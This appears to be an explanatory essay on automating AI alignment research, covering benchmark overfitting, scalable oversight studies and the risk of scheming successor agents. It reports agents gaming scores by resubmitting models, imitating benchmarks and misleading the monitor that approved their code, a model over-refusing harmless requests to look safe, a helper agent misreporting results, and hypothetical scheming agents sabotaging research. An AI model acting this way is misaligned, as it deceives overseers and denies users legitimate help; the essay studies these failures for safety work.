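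The first version of Chen, Wen and Kirchner's study, titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, claimed that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decided whether a fix worked. The revised version instead mentions benchmarks chosen in advance, which is more accurate because fallible humans had chosen them. Its title also drops "Reliably" and limits the claim to "Well-characterized" failures.

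#### What happened with only one benchmark

The team also tested what would happen if they chose the measure less carefully. A group of agents optimised a single benchmark for prompt injection and closed 70.9% of the gap. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, their method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and −11.9% on the other, where it made the model slightly worse.

A larger test on jailbreaks gave a similar result. Three groups of agents each optimised for a different benchmark, and all three made progress. But on average, their winning methods made almost no difference on benchmarks the agents hadn't seen.

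Someone who knew only the first score would have thought the failure was mostly fixed. Knowledge of training methods would not have corrected this impression, because the training had worked as intended and the mistake was to assume that the benchmark measured the whole failure.

#### A higher score from refusing more

In another experiment, twelve agents spent a week training a model with 32 billion parameters to avoid ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. Their highest score was 48.0, but that attempt did not meet the team's rules. The highest score among attempts that met the rules was 21.6.

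The rejected model had improved partly by refusing more harmless requests. A model that refuses to answer can't give a harmful answer, so refusal is the easiest way to look safe. The team had added a check for this before the experiment began. They also checked for meaningless text, which a judge would rate as harmless, and for signs that the model had learned to recognise a test.

Without the check for refusals, the agents' score would have more than doubled, and a builder who had never heard of this problem would have had no reason to doubt it. This is very close to the situation Wentworth describes, except that the builder lacks expertise about the measure rather than the method.

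An expert's time is also best spent improving the measure, because a change such as adding a check for refusals improves the selection among hundreds of training methods, rather than improving just one method.

#### Cheating by the agents

The team searched the records of all 1,601 attempts for cheating and excluded the 39 (2.4%) in which they found it. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model in case random variation gave it a higher score. In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor that approved its code. Some attempts did more than one of these. Only one excluded attempt had reached the top three for its failure, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well.

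The rate is low partly because the team had learned from the first experiment. The agents had to submit a whole trained model and received only overall scores, so they could no longer extract labels by changing one answer at a time. The 2.4% also includes only the cheating a monitor could find, mostly by reading the agents' reasoning. The team doesn't think these agents tried hard to hide their cheating, but a future agent might.

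### Why designing the measure is conceptual work

Owen Cotton-Barratt's division of alignment work separates the tasks these agents did from the ones people did for them. In November 2026, Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, distinguished:

- **empirical research**, which means designing and running experiments once people know what they are aiming for
- **conceptual research**, which means working out what to aim for, how to achieve it and how to measure it
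- **direct alignment work**, which means making a particular AI system more aligned, for example by checking its training data or monitoring it during training.

He compares empirical research to science and direct alignment work to engineering. Most of the August study was empirical research, because the agents were learning which training methods raise a score. The attempt to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 was closer to direct alignment work.

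Researchers usually design a measure as part of an experiment, and Cotton-Barratt says designing it is often the hardest part. He still groups this design work with conceptual research because of how automation is likely to proceed. As AI companies automate capabilities research, their agents will also learn to run alignment experiments, which require largely the same skills. But an agent could become excellent at running experiments without getting any better at deciding what to measure. Conceptual research is harder to automate because there is no clear way to tell whether it is making progress.

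For builders, this is another reason not to compete with the AI companies' research agents. A good measure also becomes more valuable when experiments are easy to run, because agents can make much more progress once somebody gives them the right number to improve. Cotton-Barratt suggests that a good idea for a benchmark could help even without a finished implementation.

His grouping is slightly too simple, because people can test some properties of a measure. They can plant a failure in a model and see whether a benchmark detects it, and Anthropic's evaluation agent had already produced tests that usually passed this check. They can also see whether a method that does well on one benchmark does well on another. An AI agent could improve a benchmark in both respects. But somebody still has to decide whether the planted failure resembles the one they are worried about, because that can't be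 determined from a score.

Cotton-Barratt also warns that people might be better at aligning a system than at measuring how aligned it is. In that case, training it according to their best judgement could work better than optimising their best measure. The rejected model that refused too much is a small example, because agents free to pursue the highest score would have found a worse method. A company could reduce this risk by using agents to compare training methods that researchers already have good reasons to trust, and by requiring a separate explanation for any method whose only advantage is its score.

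He thinks systems that could do conceptual research well would come close to solving alignment, because they could also prepare the experiments and the direct work. He sees automated experiments and direct alignment work mainly as ways to avoid a catastrophe for long enough to build such systems. On this view, the August study is useful progress, but the agents haven't begun the conceptual research, which matters most.

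### Preparing a problem for the agents

Anthropic has released the code for its automated researchers, so a builder can start by checking whether the failure has several good benchmarks that don't all test it in the same way. The experiments on prompt injection and jailbreaks suggest that if there is only one benchmark, the agents will learn to pass it and little else.

The builder should then list the easiest ways to raise the score without fixing the failure, and add a check for each. An alignment researcher can probably name several in a short conversation. A trial run will reveal others if somebody reads the highest-scoring methods, including those the rules rejected. In the weak-to-strong experiment, even the experts discovered the shortcuts only by letting the agents try.

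At least one test should stay out of the selection process. Chen and colleagues used the held-out benchmark to choose which leading method to test further, so it was no longer an independent test of that method. They could still use Petri for that because they hadn't used it to choose.

A more interesting opportunity is to build tests for failures that have no benchmark. Some of these failures are too new or too rare for anyone to have made one, so agents have nothing to optimise. Chen and colleagues propose a tool that would turn a few transcripts of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test for it. The test would have to provoke the failure reliably without the model recognising that it was being tested.

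A good engineer could build much of this tool without years of experience in alignment research, because the researcher who found the failure would supply the examples. The tool could still copy the wrong feature of those examples. If a model concealed a mistake in three conversations about accounting, the generated test might measure accounting skill rather than concealment, and the researcher would have to read the test to notice.

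## Work that experts themselves cannot reliably check

A benchmark can show that a training method makes a model less deceptive, but somebody still has to decide whether all the results together make the model safe to deploy. A builder without alignment expertise can rely on experts for most decisions, but perhaps not for this one, because the experts' own judgement may be systematically wrong.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan to automate alignment research could fail because experts cannot reliably check some of the work, even if none of the AI agents are scheming. The agents could produce a convincing but badly mistaken case that the next model is safe, and human reviewers might find nothing wrong with it.

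### From one agent to the next

Their version of the plan starts with Agent 0, an AI that a company has good reason to think isn't scheming. Human researchers and many copies of Agent 0 work on aligning a more capable successor, Agent 1, and estimate the probability that it is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the company deploys Agent 1, which then helps assess Agent 2. People hand over more of the work each time. The hope is that each agent is only slightly more capable than the one before, so the earlier agent can do the research needed to align it.

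Bowkis and colleagues call the estimate an overall safety assessment. It may be a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use), a risk report or just one person's judgement. It has to be calibrated, which means that about 1% of the models given a 1% chance of scheming should be scheming.

Bowkis and colleagues focus on the case where the plan fails but people believe it has succeeded. They set aside two other ways it could fail. Agent 0 could have been scheming all along and sabotaged the research, or nobody might find a way to align the next agent, in which case people would at least know they had failed.

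The assessment depends on several fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. Somebody has to judge how much they can infer about the next agent from an honesty test or an experiment on a weaker model, combine many uncertain results into one probability, and decide whether the research omits anything important. If people's judgement on these tasks is flawed, agents trained on it will learn the flaws, and the same people will then review the agents' work.

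Suppose reviewers are too easily reassured by written reasoning that sounds candid. During training, they reward agents for treating such reasoning as strong evidence of honesty. An agent then clears a model because its reasoning sounds candid, and the reviewers find the agent's report convincing.

### Errors that survive review

Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI-generated research to be harder to spot than errors in human research. One reason is that training on human approval removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the rest. Suppose an agent's reports contain 100 errors and reviewers catch 80. If training removes exactly the kinds of error they catch, the reports get much better, but reviewers catch none of the 20 errors that remain, so a clean review is weaker evidence than before that a report is correct.

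Agents make some mistakes that people rarely make, such as saving a test for scheming under a file name that reveals its purpose. Reviewers may miss these because they mostly look for the mistakes they know from human work. Copies of one model share their weights and training data, so they are more likely than two human researchers to make the same errors. Agents can also write far more than people can read carefully, which puts reviewers under pressure to hurry. A method for aligning superintelligent systems might even rely on concepts that no person can follow, in which case nobody could check it.

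These problems get worse if agents invent the measures as well as the experiments. A hidden flaw in a measure affects every later study that uses it.

Many errors in current AI research are easy to catch, and Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how much harder AI errors are to spot than human ones. Researchers can also check agents in ways they can't check colleagues, such as giving an agent a finished project with a known answer, or running it a hundred times on the same problem and comparing the results. But Carlsmith points out that researchers often have good evidence that a colleague is honestly trying to do good work. They may not have that evidence about an AI system, so they have to judge the work itself more strictly.

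### Why trial and error may come too late

Scientists have often been wrong for decades and still made progress, because later experiments exposed their mistakes. Physicists, for example, eventually gave up the aether. Experiments correct mistakes less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test.

An alignment assessment may not get a decisive test until the system is deployed. If the assessment is too optimistic, a company could release a misaligned system before anyone finds the error. Carlsmith makes a similar comparison with capabilities research, where after a mistake a training run usually fails and the team tries again. A mistake in a safety case for a dangerous system might leave no one able to try again.

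Small increases in capability from one agent to the next ought to help if people can notice when they have assessed an agent wrongly. If Agent 1 is only slightly more capable than Agent 0, an error in assessing it might do limited harm, and people might learn from it before they assess Agent 2. But a scheming agent has a reason to behave well until it is capable enough to succeed, so several generations could pass without any sign of trouble.

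Researchers can test methods on current models, which often state bad intentions in their written reasoning or deceive people in obvious ways. Bowkis and colleagues agree that this is useful but warn that methods tested on systems weaker than people may stop working on stronger ones.

### Ten clean reports

Even if every single report is sound, people can combine them wrongly. Suppose the odds are even that a model is scheming, and ten research reports then clear it. Each report had a 90% chance of clearing the model if it isn't scheming and a 30% chance if it is. One clean report therefore divides the odds of scheming by three. If the reports are independent, ten of them give

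odds of scheming = (0.3 / 0.9)^10 = 1 / 59,049

which is a probability of about 0.002%.

Now suppose all ten reports use the same method, and there is a 10% chance that this method is blind to the kind of scheming in question. A blind method would clear a scheming model 90% of the time too, just like a harmless one. The calculation becomes

odds of scheming = 0.9 × (0.3 / 0.9)^10 + 0.1 ≈ 0.1

and the probability is about 9%, more than 5,000 times as high.

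If the method cannot detect scheming, its reports contain no information, and the odds that the model is scheming stay even. Ten clean reports also raise the chance that the method cannot detect scheming from 10% to 18%, because a working method would almost certainly have flagged a scheming model at least once. The chance that the model is scheming is therefore about half of 18%, or 9%.

| Clean reports | Chance of scheming if the reports are independent | Chance if their shared method may be blind |
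|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 29% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 9.1% |
| 100 | practically zero | 9.1% |

After about five reports, more reports using the same method add little. But if five clean reports use one method and five use another, and each method independently has a 10% chance of being unable to detect scheming, the probability of scheming falls to about 1%. A funder who already has five clean reports should therefore pay for a different method rather than another 95 reports using the same one.

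The numbers are invented, but Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar case in which ten papers conclude that the next agent isn't scheming, and all ten assume the same theory of how language models acquire their character. A reviewer could check every page without finding a mistake, especially if they believe the theory too.

Some shared assumptions are easy to find, as when two papers rely on the same interpretability technique. Others are unknown. Assumptions can also stop being true. If a new model learns to interfere with its own training, every paper that assumed this wouldn't happen becomes unreliable at once.

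Asking an agent to pick the few most important papers would make the findings easier to combine, but people would have to trust the agent's choice. A more promising method is the Bayesian belief network, which engineers who write safety cases use to diagram how pieces of evidence depend on each other. An engineer without alignment expertise could build most of a similar tool for alignment research, which would list each report's assumptions and show which conclusions would no longer hold if one of them were false. The tool would still leave out any assumption that nobody had thought to list, so users should enter a probability, even a guessed one, that the reports share an unknown flaw.

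### Training on easier tasks

If people can't judge a task well enough to train agents on it directly, they might train the agents on an easier task and hope that the skill carries over. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. Nobody can reliably grade such designs, but people can train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, because those results are known. An agent that predicts them well may have learned a good deal about what makes models behave honestly.

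It may also have learned only how models behave in those tests. If the tests measure honesty badly, predicting their results better won't fix that. Such progress can also be narrow. In the August 2026 experiment on automated researchers, agents that did very well on one prompt injection benchmark made almost no difference on two others.

Models have become good writers, but this is weak evidence that they will become good at tasks that people judge wrongly. Bowkis and colleagues argue that most people can tell good writing from bad, so developers could train models on human judgements of it. They are replying to people who expect that training on more and more tasks with clear answers will eventually make models good at fuzzy work too.

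Researchers can at least study how well an agent's skills carry over from problems people can grade to harder ones. *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* suggests sorting problems by difficulty. If people can grade levels 1 and 2 but not level 3, they can train an agent on level 1 and test it on level 2. A good result is some evidence that training on level 2 would work for level 3, but people can't confirm that it did because they can't grade level 3. The evidence is weakest if something important changes at the point where people can no longer grade the work, or if the agent is scheming and behaves well only on problems that people can grade.

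### Can non-experts judge experts' work with AI help?

Scalable oversight methods are meant to help people judge work they cannot reliably check unaided. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Other methods break a difficult question into easier ones that people can answer separately.

To test such a method, researchers need a task where somebody knows the right answer. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment called sandwiching, in which a model is more capable at a task than the non-experts who supervise it but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only score the result at the end. This puts the non-experts in the position experts may be in once AI systems surpass them.

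#### An encouraging start in 2022

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version at Anthropic, replacing the experts with questions whose answers were already known. Some were multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects. Others were about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which participants could consult for only five minutes. Participants could ask an unreliable AI assistant anything they liked.

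People working with the assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they had on their own. This was promising because the method was only a conversation.

The study was very small, with five people on each task and 100 questions. The team also excluded one person from each group who, without help, did much better than the others (84% against 57% on the exam questions, and 89% against 49% on the stories). This was reasonable because those two could hardly count as non-experts, but it left only four people per task.

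#### Worse than copying the answer

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the 2022 data. On the exam questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to be right. This suggests that cross-examining the assistant helped less than it had seemed to. Some participants may have answered the questions they knew and copied the assistant on the rest.

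A person who answers the questions they know and accepts the model's answers to the rest can do better than either would alone. Suppose the person knows 40% of the answers, and the model is right 65% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. Together they get 40% + 60% × 65% = 79%, without the person catching any errors by questioning the model. The advantage disappears once the model knows everything the person knows, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant to address.

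Recchia and colleagues then ran a study in which 192 people answered questions that required specialised knowledge of law, medicine or Lojban, an invented language. Each person got four questions, each with two possible answers, and could interrogate GPT-3.5 about them. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. Its initial answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

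People scored 55% by themselves and 71% after talking to the model. Copying its initial answers would have given them 75%. They got the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model had been wrong, but got the wrong answer in roughly 100 cases where it had been right.

Half the participants read arguments for both answers before the conversation. This didn't significantly improve their scores overall, though they did better on the questions the model had got wrong. That could be a good trade-off in safety work if accepting a false claim that a model is safe does far more harm than rejecting a true one.

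In another study by the same team, people researched GPT-4's answers online, some with guidance from GPT-4 and some without. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones, so spending more time checking can make people trust an error more.

The result comes from an old model, GPT-3.5, and from paid volunteers who weren't alignment researchers and spent about seven minutes on each question. But Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments that supports it. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together typically improved performance when the person was better at the task and reduced it when the AI was better.

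#### Using what each expert knows

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses experts' partial knowledge to estimate how often a model is right on tasks that are beyond any single expert. A cardiologist, for example, may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be sure that it isn't the heart. Suppose each question has five possible answers and an expert rules out one of the four wrong ones at random. The expert will then rule out a quarter of the model's wrong answers, on average, so if experts rule out 5% of all the model's answers, about 20% are wrong.

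Combining what different experts know could be very useful for alignment questions that need knowledge from several fields. But it requires each expert to be right about their own part, so it can't replace knowledge that nobody has.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the sandwiching idea to a more practical task. A user without much software expertise guides a model in writing a document that describes what the user wants. An expert who took no part in the process then judges how well the document matches what the user wants, so this experiment also depends on a judge who can recognise a good result.

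AI companies don't yet seem to rely on these methods. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading developer using such an oversight protocol in production. It also reports no known research on how people could oversee the huge volume of code and experiments that automated researchers produce.

#### Breaking the question into parts

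Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing methods will work for safety assessments. When a question is broken into smaller ones, some of them remain matters of judgement. For example, a reviewer may have to decide how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to the next agent, and experts may disagree about that as much as about the original question. Breaking up the question still helps if people judge the parts better than the whole, but nobody knows how often they do in alignment research.

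The separate answers also have to be combined. In a debate about a deductive argument, one false step is enough to reject the conclusion, so a judge may only need to examine that step. But a safety assessment combines many probabilities, and a mistake about how they are related can change the result from 0.002% to 9%. Bowkis and colleagues don't think any existing method handles this properly.

Carlsmith also finds it hard to imagine a huge team of average online workers correctly judging new research in string theory, however many small tasks they divided it into and however many AI debates they heard. But he adds that at first, people only need to recognise research as good as that of the best human experts, which should be considerably easier than judging superhuman research.

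### Automating the checkable research first

Carlsmith proposes starting with research that people can check. Some of this work only has to make a number go up or down, while normal science also involves interpreting experiments and testing those interpretations with more experiments. Even Einstein's theory of relativity counts as checkable rather than conceptual, because people could test its predictions.

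*Video and Transcript of Talk on Automating Alignment* describes a "one-two punch" of automating empirical research first and then using it to automate conceptual research. Agents would run thousands of experiments on how to judge research better, how AI behaviour carries over from one kind of task to another, and how to read a model's aims from its internal activity. If people could tell that an agent was honestly trying to do good work, they could give its conceptual research more weight even where they couldn't fully check it.

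Carlsmith argues that the plan isn't necessarily circular. People may not need to do much conceptual research to build agents that can do it, just as they wouldn't necessarily have to do a lot of physics to create an AI system that can do physics. He is cautiously optimistic that the first stage needs no major conceptual advance that experiments can't test, but he doesn't assume it.

#### Testing oversight where nobody knows the answers

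Experiments on oversight usually need known answers, which are scarce in the fields most like conceptual alignment research. *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* suggests several substitutes:

- keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them
- put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and see whether people who missed them can find them with AI help
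- have models forecast events that happened after their training data ends
- simulate a small society, ask what will happen in it and run the simulation to find out.

These tests also use planted failures and known outcomes, but to check reasoning instead of behaviour. A builder could run the philosophy test fairly cheaply with the help of a few good philosophers, although the philosophers could plant only mistakes they understand.

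#### Where the plan could break down

An agent can offer a valuable idea that people can check and still omit a more important one. A researcher who asks whether a safety case is missing anything can check any gap the agent names, but has nothing to check if the agent names none. Rewarding agents for verifiable insights doesn't solve this, because nobody can tell how many insights an agent missed.

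Carlsmith acknowledges that showing the first generation of these agents to be safe is partly a conceptual project, since somebody has to turn many kinds of evidence into one assessment of risk. He thinks the project may not require much new conceptual work. Bowkis and colleagues expect people to get that assessment wrong, and think even a sound body of experiments can lead to a badly wrong conclusion. They disagree partly about how large a step each generation takes. An assessment of an agent only slightly better than today's can draw on much more relevant evidence than an assessment of a superintelligence.

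Carlsmith also argues that people learned to build rockets and nuclear reactors almost entirely through research they could test or check formally. But rocket engineers could see their early rockets explode and build better ones. Their example supports doing as much testable research as possible, though it doesn't show that such research will be enough when a failure could be hidden or irreversible.

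He takes some comfort in expecting companies to spend a lot of money on the problem, because they want AI systems to do good work in biology, engineering and business strategy, where quality is also hard to judge. But the solutions may come too late for alignment if companies automate capabilities research first. Alignment is also a young field with few examples of excellent work to train on, so even honest and capable agents may need a lot of effort from the few available experts.

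Scheming would make the plan much harder. Agents might sabotage the research, hold back their best ideas, or fake good behaviour in the experiments that test whether people can trust them. Carlsmith thinks people might still get useful experimental work from such agents if they could check it very thoroughly and prevent the agents from doing harm. He finds the prospect frightening and says people should first look for another plan. He is more pessimistic about getting safe conceptual research from them, because people can't check it as well.

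### Agents with an open question

The plan's first stage requires agents that do normal science well, which is more than raising a score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but not yet published, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the results. The team calls this a shadow evaluation.

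One question, from a paper with authors at the UK's AI Security Institute, was about how language models take on different personas and how well people can control this. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model usage and additional money for GPUs.

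The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The team fixed one bug in the agent software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Before the experiment, 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to hit errors they couldn't resolve.

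The original authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. They found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own, but the agents tested those ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data and gave them up too soon. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other tried and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then spent most of the remaining time on a paper about why the task couldn't be done. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, said it was a "huge leap" to claim that no signals exist because a few had failed.

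Nguyen caught the unsupported conclusion because he knew the question well, and someone who knew only as much as the agent might have missed it. A safety assessment could contain the same kind of error, such as concluding that there is no scheming because a few tests found none.

#### Good criticism, badly used

The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But it listed serious flaws alongside trivial ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. Neither agent went back to look for a better approach, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

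This suggests that AI systems may be better at criticising research than at doing it, which would help people who have to judge research. The experiment can't confirm this, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as good.

The agents didn't deceive anyone. They dropped their more impressive initial claims when the results were negative. Five times, a helper agent invented or misreported a result, and the main agent caught it each time. Experts could therefore see these failures, unlike the hidden errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues. The danger would be greater with agents whose papers experts accept.

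#### How much two papers can show

The team repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's agent software, and that agent failed in similar ways. It found better data, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, leaving little to test its best idea properly.

The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the core team are known for thinking that runaway AI self-improvement is unlikely any time soon. Kirgis and colleagues disclose this, and they released their reviews and some of the logs so that others can check. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited its abilities in AI research. They plan to repeat the study with newer models and more papers.

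The result still helps builders narrow down what to build. In the August 2026 experiment, agents did well when people had chosen the measure. Here, nobody had chosen one, and agents with the same underlying model couldn't decide what evidence would answer the question. Better engineering wouldn't have fixed either paper. A tool that helps a researcher design a decisive experiment, or stops an agent from abandoning an idea after one weak test, would address something that agents did badly.

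### Tests to run while somebody still knows the answer

Bowkis and colleagues suggest practising on tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't, or on research that people finished after a model's training data ends. A builder could take the notes and code from a completed project, remove the conclusion and see whether non-experts with a new tool reach it. The builder could also vary how the team divides and reviews the work to find out which arrangement catches the most mistakes.

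They also propose a contest in which one team tells an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. The errors should include a false assumption that several papers share, since a reviewer who checks papers one at a time is likely to miss it. The contest would show which kinds of error survive which kinds of review.

A different idea is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can check carefully. To score the result, another agent reads only those studies and tries to predict the conclusions of the original research. People would then have less to read and fewer results to combine. But if the original papers share a false assumption, the new studies could repeat it and still get a high score.

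Any test of this kind needs a comparison with people who accept the AI system's answer without questioning it. Without that comparison, questioning the model would have seemed to help Recchia and colleagues' participants greatly, since their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%. The builder should also report separately how often people caught the system's errors, because a tool can raise the average score just by making people more likely to agree with a system that is usually right.
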